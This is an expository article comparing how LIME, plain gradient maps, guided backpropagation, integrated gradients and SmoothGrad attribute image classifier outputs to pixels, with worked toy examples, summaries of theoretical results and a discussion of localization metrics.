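# LIME, integrated gradients, saliency maps and guided backpropagation compared: which finds the relevant regions of an image?

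## How LIME and the three gradient methods score an image

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". It returns a label and a confidence score, but no explanation. Over the past decade or so, researchers have built dozens of methods that try to partly explain the output by scoring how much each pixel or region contributed to it. Four of them are the plain gradient map (2013), guided backpropagation (2014), LIME (2016) and integrated gradients (2017). LIME hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. The other three use the network's derivatives, which measure how fast the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

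These methods often give different maps for the same picture. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method best reflects the classifier. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as an absent pixel and which image a method compares against. These choices appear in the methods' formulas.

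### What the network outputs and what a map adds

A color photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network turns the list into one raw score S per class. Most classifiers then apply a softmax function, which converts the raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σₖ exp(S(k))

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, call the raw scores logits and treat them as the model's actual output. Whether a method explains the raw score or the probability matters because the probability of "husky" can rise when only the score for "wolf" falls. The plain gradient map, introduced by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, uses derivatives of the raw score, while the standard LIME software takes a function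 that returns probabilities. Someone who runs both without modification may therefore be comparing explanations of two different numbers.

An attribution map is the output of a function that takes a classifier, an image and a class, and returns one score for each input value. In a color image, each pixel has three scores, which have to be combined into one. Gevaert and colleagues say this is usually done by taking the average or the largest absolute value.

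Simonyan and colleagues called their 2013 method a "class saliency map", but many later writers use "saliency map" for any heatmap of this sort. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists half a dozen other names for the family and calls the 2013 method "Vanilla Gradient". "Attribution map" is a less ambiguous name for the family, and "plain gradient map" for the 2013 method.

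A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the differences between the methods visible. It takes four gray pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and outputs

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the standard activation function in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output f grows with the sum of pixels 1 and 2 until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. Pixels 3 and 4 have no influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-pixel version of this function. Two inputs are enough to distinguish the methods: a bright image, (1, 1, 0.5, 0), with output 1, and a dim image, (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0), with output 0.6.

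### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = wᵀI + b. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but in the neighborhood of a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

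The saliency map gives each pixel the largest absolute value of w across its three color channels. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues illustrated the method by averaging ten maps for each picture, computed from cropped and mirrored copies.

A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot, which is not quite the same as the pixel contributing a lot to the score. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a pixel that counts against the class looks the same as one that counts for it.

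The plain gradient map is blank on the bright image. The number inside the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU outputs zero and stays at zero under any small change to the pixels. All four derivatives are therefore zero, even though painting pixels 1 and 2 black would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is known as saturation. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, but it also gives a blank map. On the dim image, the ReLU is active and the gradient is 1, 1, 0, 0, which correctly identifies pixels 1 and 2.

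Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the same flattening makes gradients in real networks highlight irrelevant features. Their evidence at that point in the paper is a single photograph of a fireboat, which shows that the problem can occur in practice but not how often.

### Guided backpropagation

A backward pass starts at the class score and carries a signal down through the layers to the pixels. The methods in this family differ in what they do when the signal arrives at a ReLU. Write X for the number that went into the ReLU during the forward run, R for the signal arriving from above, and 1(…) for a switch that equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The plain gradient passes on

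R · 1(X > 0)

so it blocks the signal wherever the ReLU was off. An older technique, the deconvolutional network or DeconvNet of Zeiler and Fergus, ignores the forward run and blocks negative signals instead: R · 1(R > 0). Guided backpropagation, due to Springenberg and colleagues, applies both conditions:

R · 1(X > 0) · 1(R > 0)

Four ReLUs with made-up numbers show the difference.

| Number into the ReLU (X) | Signal from above (R) | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
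|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation also takes one forward pass and one backward pass, but the user has to change how the network computes the backward pass. The method discards negative signals at every layer, so the values that reach the pixels are no longer the derivative of the class score.

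Discarding negative signals can also remove evidence in favor of a class. In the four-pixel classifier, pixels 1 and 2 raise the output by shrinking a quantity that the last step subtracts. The signal that reaches the ReLU is therefore −1, and guided backpropagation discards it. The resulting map is zero everywhere for every input, including the bright and dim images. Sundararajan and colleagues give a related example in which a feature steadily lowers the output and still receives a score of zero. In a full-size network the map is not blank, because many paths from pixel to score meet no negative signal, but it leaves out whatever runs through the other paths.

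### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues built integrated gradients around a requirement they call Sensitivity. If an image and a reference image differ in one feature only, and the classifier's output differs too, then that feature must get a score other than zero. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both break this rule. The reference image x′ stands for "nothing there", and for photographs they suggest a black one. The method walks in a straight line from the reference to the real image x, adds up the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has traveled:

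IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the classifier's output for the class in question, and α runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the image). In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of its value. The method therefore needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, compared with one for the plain gradient.

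The scores satisfy completeness, which means that their sum over all pixels is F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference. If the output for the reference is near zero, the scores divide the whole output for the image among the pixels. If a user adds up the scores and the sum does not match F(x) − F(x′), m is too small.

On the bright four-pixel image, the point at position α along the path is (α, α, α/2, 0). The ReLU is active while 2α is below 1, so the derivative for pixel 1 is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average derivative is 0.5, and the pixel's value changes by 1 along the path, so its score is 0.5. Pixel 2 also scores 0.5, and pixels 3 and 4 score 0. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. With m = 20, the approximation gives 0.45 for each of the first two pixels, because nine of the twenty points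 fall on the active half. The sum is then 0.9, a sign that more steps are needed. With m = 300, each of the two scores is 0.497.

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the choice of reference image are both possible weaknesses of the formula. With a black reference, the factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black object scores zero however much the classifier depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a reference that carries no signal as well as having a near-zero output. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, but with that picture as the reference, the map would partly reflect the alterations. They note that random noise would also qualify as an empty image, but prefer black partly because it may give cleaner edges. Sarpong and Commey list the average image, samples from the training data and a blurred copy as other common references.

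The straight path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only path that treats interchangeable pixels alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

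Integrated gradients keeps the sign of each pixel's score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They saw positive scores around the rim of each lesion and negative scores inside it, and concluded that the network responds to the boundary. Absolute values would have hidden this difference by highlighting the whole lesion.

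### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is an add-on to the gradient methods. Its premise, as *Saliency Maps* explains it, is that training gives a network no incentive to keep its derivatives smooth, so they fluctuate wildly between nearly identical images. The remedy is to add random noise to the image N times, compute a map for each noisy copy and take the average:

SG(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ R(x + gᵢ)

R is the underlying map, usually the plain gradient, and each gᵢ is Gaussian noise. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range and about 50 copies, which means computing about 50 gradients.

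Noise of that size does little to fix saturation. On the bright four-pixel image, the ReLU becomes active only if the noise lowers the sum of pixels 1 and 2 from 2 to below 1. At the 20% level, this happens in about one in 5,000 noisy copies, so a typical run still produces a blank map.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier at all, including ones whose inner workings the user cannot see. The idea is to replace the complicated classifier f, near one image, with a model g simple enough to read. Formally LIME looks for the g that minimizes

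L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f on altered copies of the image, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity. For images g is a linear model whose inputs are superpixels: connected patches of similar pixels, which a segmentation algorithm cuts out beforehand.

The original paper leaves a good deal open. What most people run is the Python package, whose behavior Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out in formulas. With the defaults in the reference pages of the LIME package, the steps are these:

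1. Cut the image into d superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift. One of Garreau and Mardaoui's example pictures has 72.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, toss a fair coin for every superpixel, and if it comes up tails paint that superpixel over with its own average color. The user can choose one fixed color instead, such as black.
3. Run the classifier on all 1,000 copies and note the probabilities yᵢ.
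4. Give each copy a weight πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25. D is the cosine distance between the copy's on/off pattern and the pattern with everything on. If s of the d superpixels are hidden, D = 1 − √(1 − s/d).
5. Fit a linear model to the on/off patterns zᵢ by ridge regression, which means choosing the coefficients β that minimize Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − βᵀzᵢ)² + λ‖β‖², with λ = 1.
6. Highlight the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

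LIME runs the network forward 1,000 times and needs no backward pass. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image for Google's Inception network.

Step 2 is only loosely local, because hardly any copy closely resembles the original. With 72 superpixels, each hidden with probability one half, about 95% of the copies have between 28 and 44 superpixels hidden, and their weights lie between roughly 0.32 and 0.68. The 2016 paper describes a different scheme, which picks at random both how many superpixels stay visible and which ones, so it does produce some nearly complete images. That scheme grays out hidden superpixels, uses Euclidean distance between images, and keeps only K superpixels in the final model (K = 10 in the paper's example picture).

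Other libraries have different defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image* uses 5,000 samples and a kernel width ν of 25. With cosine distances, which cannot exceed 1 here, this width makes all the weights almost equal. Xplique's *Lime* uses 150 samples, Euclidean distance and a width of 45. A published LIME result is therefore hard to interpret without its settings. Random sampling also adds some uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out for LIME in general.

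Garreau and Mardaoui show that as the width grows and the weights become equal, a superpixel's coefficient approaches the average output with that superpixel visible minus the average output with it hidden. The four-pixel example has only two segments, so one can run all four on/off patterns and quickly calculate the coefficients from these averages.

If the bright image is cut into segments {1,2} and {3,4} and hidden segments are replaced with black, the output is 1 whenever {1,2} is visible and 0 whenever it is hidden. The coefficients are 1 and 0, and the linear model fits perfectly. If the same image is instead cut into {1,3} and {2,4}, either segment alone keeps the output at 1, because the classifier needs only one of pixels 1 and 2 to be white. The output drops to 0 only when both segments are hidden. For each segment, the average output is 1 when it is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden,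 so both coefficients are 0.5. The resulting map is uniformly gray, and pixels 3 and 4, which the classifier ignores, score as high as the two it uses. Only the segmentation has changed, though experiments are needed to determine how much the choice of segmentation algorithm matters on real photographs. The linear model now misses each of the four outputs by 0.25. The package computes a goodness of fit (R²), which would be 0.67 here, but a heatmap does not display it.

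The color of the hidden segments matters just as much. By default, LIME fills a hidden segment with the segment's own average color. The package's reference page doesn't explain the argument that sets this color and has only "TODO" as its description. With the default, hiding {1,2} on the bright image changes nothing because both pixels are already white. With the other cut, hiding both segments leaves pixel 1 at 0.75 and pixel 2 at 0.5, and the output stays at 1. LIME returns coefficients of 0 and 0 with either cut. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that a segment can matter a great deal and still get a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks like it. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar objection in 2017, that nothing guarantees LIME's altered images leave the flat part of the function.

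| Method | Cost per image | Bright image (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | Dim image (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 gradient | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 altered gradient | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 20 to 300 gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 gradients | almost always 0, 0, 0, 0 | close to 1, 1, 0, 0 |
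| LIME, {1,2} and {3,4}, black | 1,000 forward runs | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 |
| LIME, {1,3} and {2,4}, black | 1,000 forward runs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| LIME, {1,2} and {3,4}, average color | 1,000 forward runs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME, {1,3} and {2,4}, average color | 1,000 forward runs | 0 and 0 | −0.1 and 0.15 |

(The costs are for real images at usual settings; the LIME scores come from an unweighted fit on all four patterns.)

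In the last entry, the segment around pixel 1 counts against the class and the segment around pixel 2 counts for it, even though the two pixels have the same value and the same role. This happens because pixel 1 shares a segment with a brighter pixel, so hiding the segment brightens pixel 1 and raises the output. If the hiding color is black instead, every LIME coefficient in the table equals the sum of the integrated gradients over its segment. Garreau and Mardaoui also found this match in experiments with sufficiently smooth classifiers.

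LIME cannot explain some classifier behavior, whatever the settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". That label can't be attributed to particular superpixels because the whole picture has the sepia tone.

### Where the object is, and what the classifier used

"The relevant region" can mean either the part of the image that contains the object or the part that the classifier's output depends on. People who judge a heatmap by eye tend to compare it with the object, which is a fair check only if the classifier's output depends on the object.

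Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, pose or position. Someone asked to mark the region relevant to "wolf" would outline the animal, or circle the snow if they knew how the classifier was trained. Judging a map by the outline of the animal is unfair here, because a map that highlights the snow would be marked wrong even though it correctly shows what the classifier used.

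Gevaert and colleagues make a related distinction between data-centric importance, which is how informative a pixel is regardless of any model, and model-centric importance, which is how much a particular model relies on it. The two differ because a classifier may use only some of the informative pixels, or may rely on pixels that are not informative in general. A map's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model's output depends on. Deletion and insertion tests aim to measure faithfulness by removing or restoring pixels in order of their scores.

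In ordinary photographs, it is often hard to tell whether an unexpected highlight comes from an error in the method or in the network. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also mark the leaf it sits on. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the leaf may really contribute to the prediction, which is plausible, but the same map would result if the method were at fault. In *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a picture of a dog next to a book "greyhound" with 35% probability. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both highlight the dog and patches around the book, either because the network used the book or because the maps are noisy. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the method from errors in the model or artifacts of altering the image, so they turned to axioms.

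### Measuring localization

Localization tests compare a map with a relevance mask, the set of pixels the test counts as the right answer. The mask may be an outline a person drew around an object, or a region the experimenters know to be decisive because they built the image or the classifier that way. Both kinds of mask use the same arithmetic, but a high test score means something different for each. We write G for the mask and Aᵢ for the score of pixel i.

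The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in each map. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside G, and a method's result is its percentage of hits over many images. With LIME, the test needs a rule for ties because all the pixels in a superpixel share one score.

The share of attribution inside the mask uses the whole map:

share = Σ Aᵢ over pixels in G / Σ Aᵢ over all pixels

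Sundararajan and colleagues describe this measure for boxes that people drew around objects. Negative scores must first be dropped or converted to absolute values, and the retina example above shows that this can change the picture. If every pixel gets the coefficient of its superpixel, LIME's result also depends on superpixel size, because a large patch of sky adds more to the total than a small eye with the same coefficient.

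Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask G. It doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. If k equals the number of pixels in G, it is also the fraction of G that those k pixels cover.

Intersection over union first turns the map into a region T, usually by keeping all pixels above some threshold, and then computes

IoU = |T ∩ G| / |T ∪ G|

that is, the area the two have in common divided by the area they cover together. It penalizes a region that is too large as well as one that misses the target. It also punishes a map that correctly marks only a small, decisive part of a large object.

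The choice of threshold affects the result, and so does any later processing. When Simonyan and colleagues used plain gradient maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, they worried that the map might catch only the most distinctive part of an object. So they used the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colors and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's, and let a color segmentation algorithm fill in the rest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system had trained on object locations. The 46.4% therefore reflects both the map and the color segmentation.

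The four-pixel classifier shows how much localization scores depend on the mask. Suppose an object covers pixels 1 and 3, while the classifier still uses pixels 1 and 2. The integrated gradients map of the bright image is 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. Its share of attribution, top-2 overlap and intersection over union are all 1 against a mask of the pixels the classifier uses, but 0.5, 0.5 and one third against a mask of the object. The uniform map that LIME gives with segments {1,3} and {2,4} has a share of 0.5 against either mask, because each mask covers half the image. A large object in a photograph also raises every method's score, so a localization score is hard to interpret without the score of a random or uniform map for comparison.

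## What mathematical analysis predicts about the maps

The four methods have very different formulas, but several research groups have proved links between them. These links predict when two maps of the same photograph should match, and when a more elaborate gradient method should add nothing to a simple one.

### What LIME converges to

LIME hides superpixels at random, so two runs on one image give slightly different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients settle down as the number n of altered copies grows. They assume that the classifier's output is bounded by some constant M, which is 1 for probabilities, and they drop the ridge penalty, which has little effect at the default settings. Then there is a fixed vector β such that LIME's coefficients lie within ε of it, with probability at least 1 − η, once n exceeds some multiple of

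max(M, M²) · ε⁻² · d⁷ · exp(4/ν²) · log(8d/η)

where d is the number of superpixels and ν the kernel width. At the default ν = 0.25, the exponential alone is exp(64), or more than 10²⁷. The theorem therefore establishes that a limit exists but gives no assurance that 1,000 copies come near it. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor for large d or small ν. In their experiments with simple classifiers, 1,000 copies were enough to match the predicted values closely.

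The limit has an explicit formula:

βⱼ = (1/c) · { σ₁ E[π f(x)] + σ₂ E[π zⱼ f(x)] + σ₃ Σ_{k≠j} E[π zₖ f(x)] }

Here x is a random altered copy, π its weight and z its on/off pattern. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on d and ν. As ν grows, they approach 1/4, −1/2, 1 and 0, every weight approaches 1, and the formula shrinks to

βⱼ = 2 · ( E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(x)] )

This is the difference between average outputs that gave the LIME coefficients in the four-pixel example.

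Garreau and Mardaoui work out LIME's coefficients for two simple cases. One is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. When LIME hides superpixels by turning them black, a shape that lies inside one superpixel gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. If the shape spreads over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide. These coefficients don't depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains, so even a sliver in a second superpixel halves the first one's coefficient. Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit agreed with these predictions.

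Because of this halving, LIME gives each piece of a shape cut into five a coefficient of about 0.06, even though hiding any one piece takes the output from 1 to 0. In a real classifier, where other things also influence the output, a finer segmentation could therefore push an indispensable part of the object out of LIME's top five segments.

The other case is a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ λᵤxᵤ. If ξ is the image and ξ̄ is the version with every superpixel hidden, the limit is

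βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

for any kernel width. With black as the hiding color, this is each weight times its pixel's value, added up over the superpixel. LIME's default color gives a stranger result. The differences between pixels and their own average add up to zero, so if the classifier weights all the pixels of a superpixel equally, the coefficient is zero however large the weight.

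### The link to integrated gradients

For a linear classifier, the derivative with respect to pixel u is a constant λᵤ, so the pixel's integrated gradient from the reference ξ̄ is λᵤ(ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ). LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is then exactly the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. For other classifiers, Garreau and Mardaoui propose the same sum as an approximation. In both cases, the reference must be the image LIME produces when it hides every superpixel. With the default settings, this image shows each superpixel in its average color, not in black.

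To test the approximation, Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and 1,000 larger ones from the ImageNet competition. They computed integrated gradients with 20 steps and compared the superpixels that scored highest under each method. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one of the top-five lists were chosen at random from 60 superpixels, the index would be 0.05.

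| Classifier | Photographs | Layers | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small VGG-style network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Small VGG-style network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Small VGG-style network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

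An index of 0.43 corresponds to about three shared superpixels out of five, and 0.35 to between two and three. Both are far above chance but too low to call the two methods interchangeable on networks of this size. The values of the coefficients differed more than the lists did. Garreau and Mardaoui judged by eye that superpixels on only one list often lay close to those on the other. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the index falls with depth. It drops further on ImageNet, but the larger images could also explain that drop, so it is weaker evidence about depth.

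The approximation should fail for classifiers with jumps. For example, the output of a random forest is flat except where it jumps, so its derivatives and integrated gradients are zero, while LIME still detects the jumps. The shape detector behaves the same way.

LIME and integrated gradients can also disagree for smooth classifiers when superpixels matter only in combination. Suppose the output is the product of the brightnesses of k superpixels, and each brightness is 1 in the image and 0 in the reference. Integrated gradients give each superpixel a score of 1/k, whereas LIME with equal weights gives 1/2^(k−1). These scores are equal for k = 2, but for k = 5 they are 0.2 and 0.0625. If a sixth superpixel adds 0.15 to the output by itself, integrated gradients rank it last of the six and LIME ranks it first. Deep networks contain many such combinations, which may be one reason for the lower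 overlap on ImageNet.

### SmoothGrad as a linear fit

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a link between SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME that they call C-LIME, for "continuous LIME". C-LIME has no superpixels. It adds Gaussian noise to every input value, records the outputs and fits an ordinary linear model, with no distance weights and no penalty on the coefficients. If both methods use noise with standard deviation σ, then in expectation they both give input i the score

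cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input. For C-LIME, this is the familiar slope of a least-squares line: the covariance of output and input divided by the variance of the input. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, which equates that slope with the average derivative of f over the noisy copies. So averaging gradients and fitting a line to outputs are two ways of estimating the same number.

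In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of perturbed copies of an image that SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs d, while the number C-LIME needs grows faster, with d · log d. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and fitting a linear model with one coefficient per value takes at least that many copies unless the fit includes a regularization penalty. Grouping the pixels into 72 superpixels makes the fit practical, but LIME's result then depends on the grouping.

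Agarwal and colleagues also show that both methods are stable, meaning that nearby inputs get similar scores. The guarantee weakens as σ shrinks or the gradients get larger. In their experiments on simulated points, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, with at most 15 features each, the two methods agreed after about 100 noisy copies. They did not test images, and the theorem doesn't extend to ordinary image LIME, which hides whole segments.

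### One fitting problem with several neighborhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fit most of these methods into one scheme. Each method looks for the linear function g that best imitates the classifier f on altered copies of the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimizes E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is the random alteration and ℓ measures the mismatch. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether g must match f's outputs or f's gradients.

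| Method | Altered copies | g has to match | Scores for a linear classifier with weights w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with signs | Gaussian noise shrinking to nothing | gradients | w |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradients | w |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs | w |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradients | w × input value |
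| LIME, zero as the hidden value | random features set to zero | outputs | w × input value |

The last column divides the methods into two groups. One group, which includes the plain gradient, estimates how sensitive the output is to each input. The other, which includes LIME and integrated gradients, estimates how much each input has contributed compared with zero. The results differ even on a linear classifier, where no approximation is needed, because LIME and integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the input value. Han and colleagues found the same two groups when they explained neural networks trained on life-expectancy and credit data.

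They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem: however well g fits f in one neighborhood, its worst error in some other neighborhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over all inputs. The proof takes the input where g is most wrong and chooses a neighborhood that includes it. The theorem rules out a method that is best for every purpose, but it doesn't show that a method fails on alterations anyone cares about, because the chosen neighborhood might be a line to some meaningless image.

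Their experiment is more useful for interpreting the tests in later sections. They altered the features that each method scored lowest and measured how much the output changed. If a method is good, the change should be small. LIME and integrated gradients did best when the features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. In both cases, the best methods were those whose own neighborhood of altered inputs resembled the test. Deletion and insertion tests on images also have to replace the removed pixels, and replacing them with black should favor methods that use black as their reference.

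Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation from the scheme because it can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function but differ in internal structure, so its map cannot be an approximation of the function. They also cite evidence that its maps depend little on the classifier.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) first analyzes an untrained network with one layer of N small convolutional filters, a ReLU, and a layer of output weights. All the filter values and output weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian centered on zero. Because the network has learned nothing about any class, a faithful map of it should look like noise.

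Consider one small patch y of the image. Filter wᵢ passes its signal on only if wᵢᵀy is positive, and the output weight for that filter is Vᵢ. Up to scale, what arrives back at the patch is

(1/N) · Σᵢ h(Vᵢ) · wᵢ · 1(wᵢᵀy > 0)

where h(V) = V for the plain gradient and h(V) = max(V, 0) for guided backpropagation. With many filters, the sum approaches the average of h(V) times the average of the filters that were switched on. Those filters all point at least partly in the direction of y. Their sideways components cancel, and what remains is a copy of y.

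The plain gradient multiplies this copy by the average of V, which is zero, so only noise is left. Guided backpropagation first discards the negative values of V, and the average of the rest is positive, so the copy remains. Together, the patches form an approximate picture of the input, whichever class the user asked about. By the formula, every patch has the same strength, so the picture keeps the pattern of each patch but not its contrast. Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof of this theorem, which makes their experimental checks more important.

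The argument depends on the filters being small, because reproducing a large patch takes far more filters than reproducing a small one. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of size 3 × 3 × 3 are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters. When each hidden unit instead took the whole picture as input, the method produced only noise with 4,096 units. Even with a smaller picture and 70,000 units, the result was worse than with 64 small filters.

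In a trained network, guided backpropagation redraws only part of the image, because the filters respond to edges and other patterns and flat background patches drop out. But the map still depends little on the chosen class. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation from different units of the first fully connected layer gives nearly the same picture, so it matters little which of those units the class score depends on most. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching from one randomly chosen class to another changed the plain gradient map much more than the guided map. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a lot but the guided map hardly at all.

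Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analyzed a wider family of methods with altered backward passes and found that most of them lose the information in the network's last layers. Several do so because they multiply many matrices without negative entries, and the product maps every signal onto a single direction. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, which is that it applies a ReLU to the signal itself. On this method, Sixt and colleagues' results agree with those of Nie and colleagues. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad use true gradients and LIME uses only outputs, so none of the three has this defect.

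### What the impossibility theorem covers

Integrated gradients have stronger axiomatic support than the other methods here. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two of those axioms, completeness and linearity, have a drawback. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, as does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory.

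The theorem concerns a user who sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on that feature near the image, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true, each in the worst case over all classifiers that fit. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

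specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing does equally well. The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the neighborhood the user asks about and that the class of possible classifiers includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces. ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

Suppose an image has a single pixel with value 1, and the reference value is 0. Classifier A outputs the pixel's value. Classifier B's output climbs from 0 to 1.2 at a pixel value of 0.8, then falls back to 1. Completeness gives the pixel a score of 1 in both cases. But darkening the pixel slightly lowers A's output and raises B's, and the user can't tell from the score which classifier they have. They can tell from the plain gradient, which is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the plain gradient always distinguishes a feature that matters from one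 that does not, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing.

The theorem covers integrated gradients but not the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation or LIME, none of which is complete in general. Bilodeau and colleagues group LIME with the local methods, which is questionable for image LIME because a hidden superpixel can be as far from the original as the reference image is. In the one-pixel example with black as the hiding color, LIME also gives both classifiers a score of 1, so it has the same problem there even though the theorem doesn't cover it.

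The result is also narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It leaves out many methods, and it limits only what a score reveals about small changes near the image. In the example above, completeness still gives the right answer about what happens when the pixel changes all the way to the reference.

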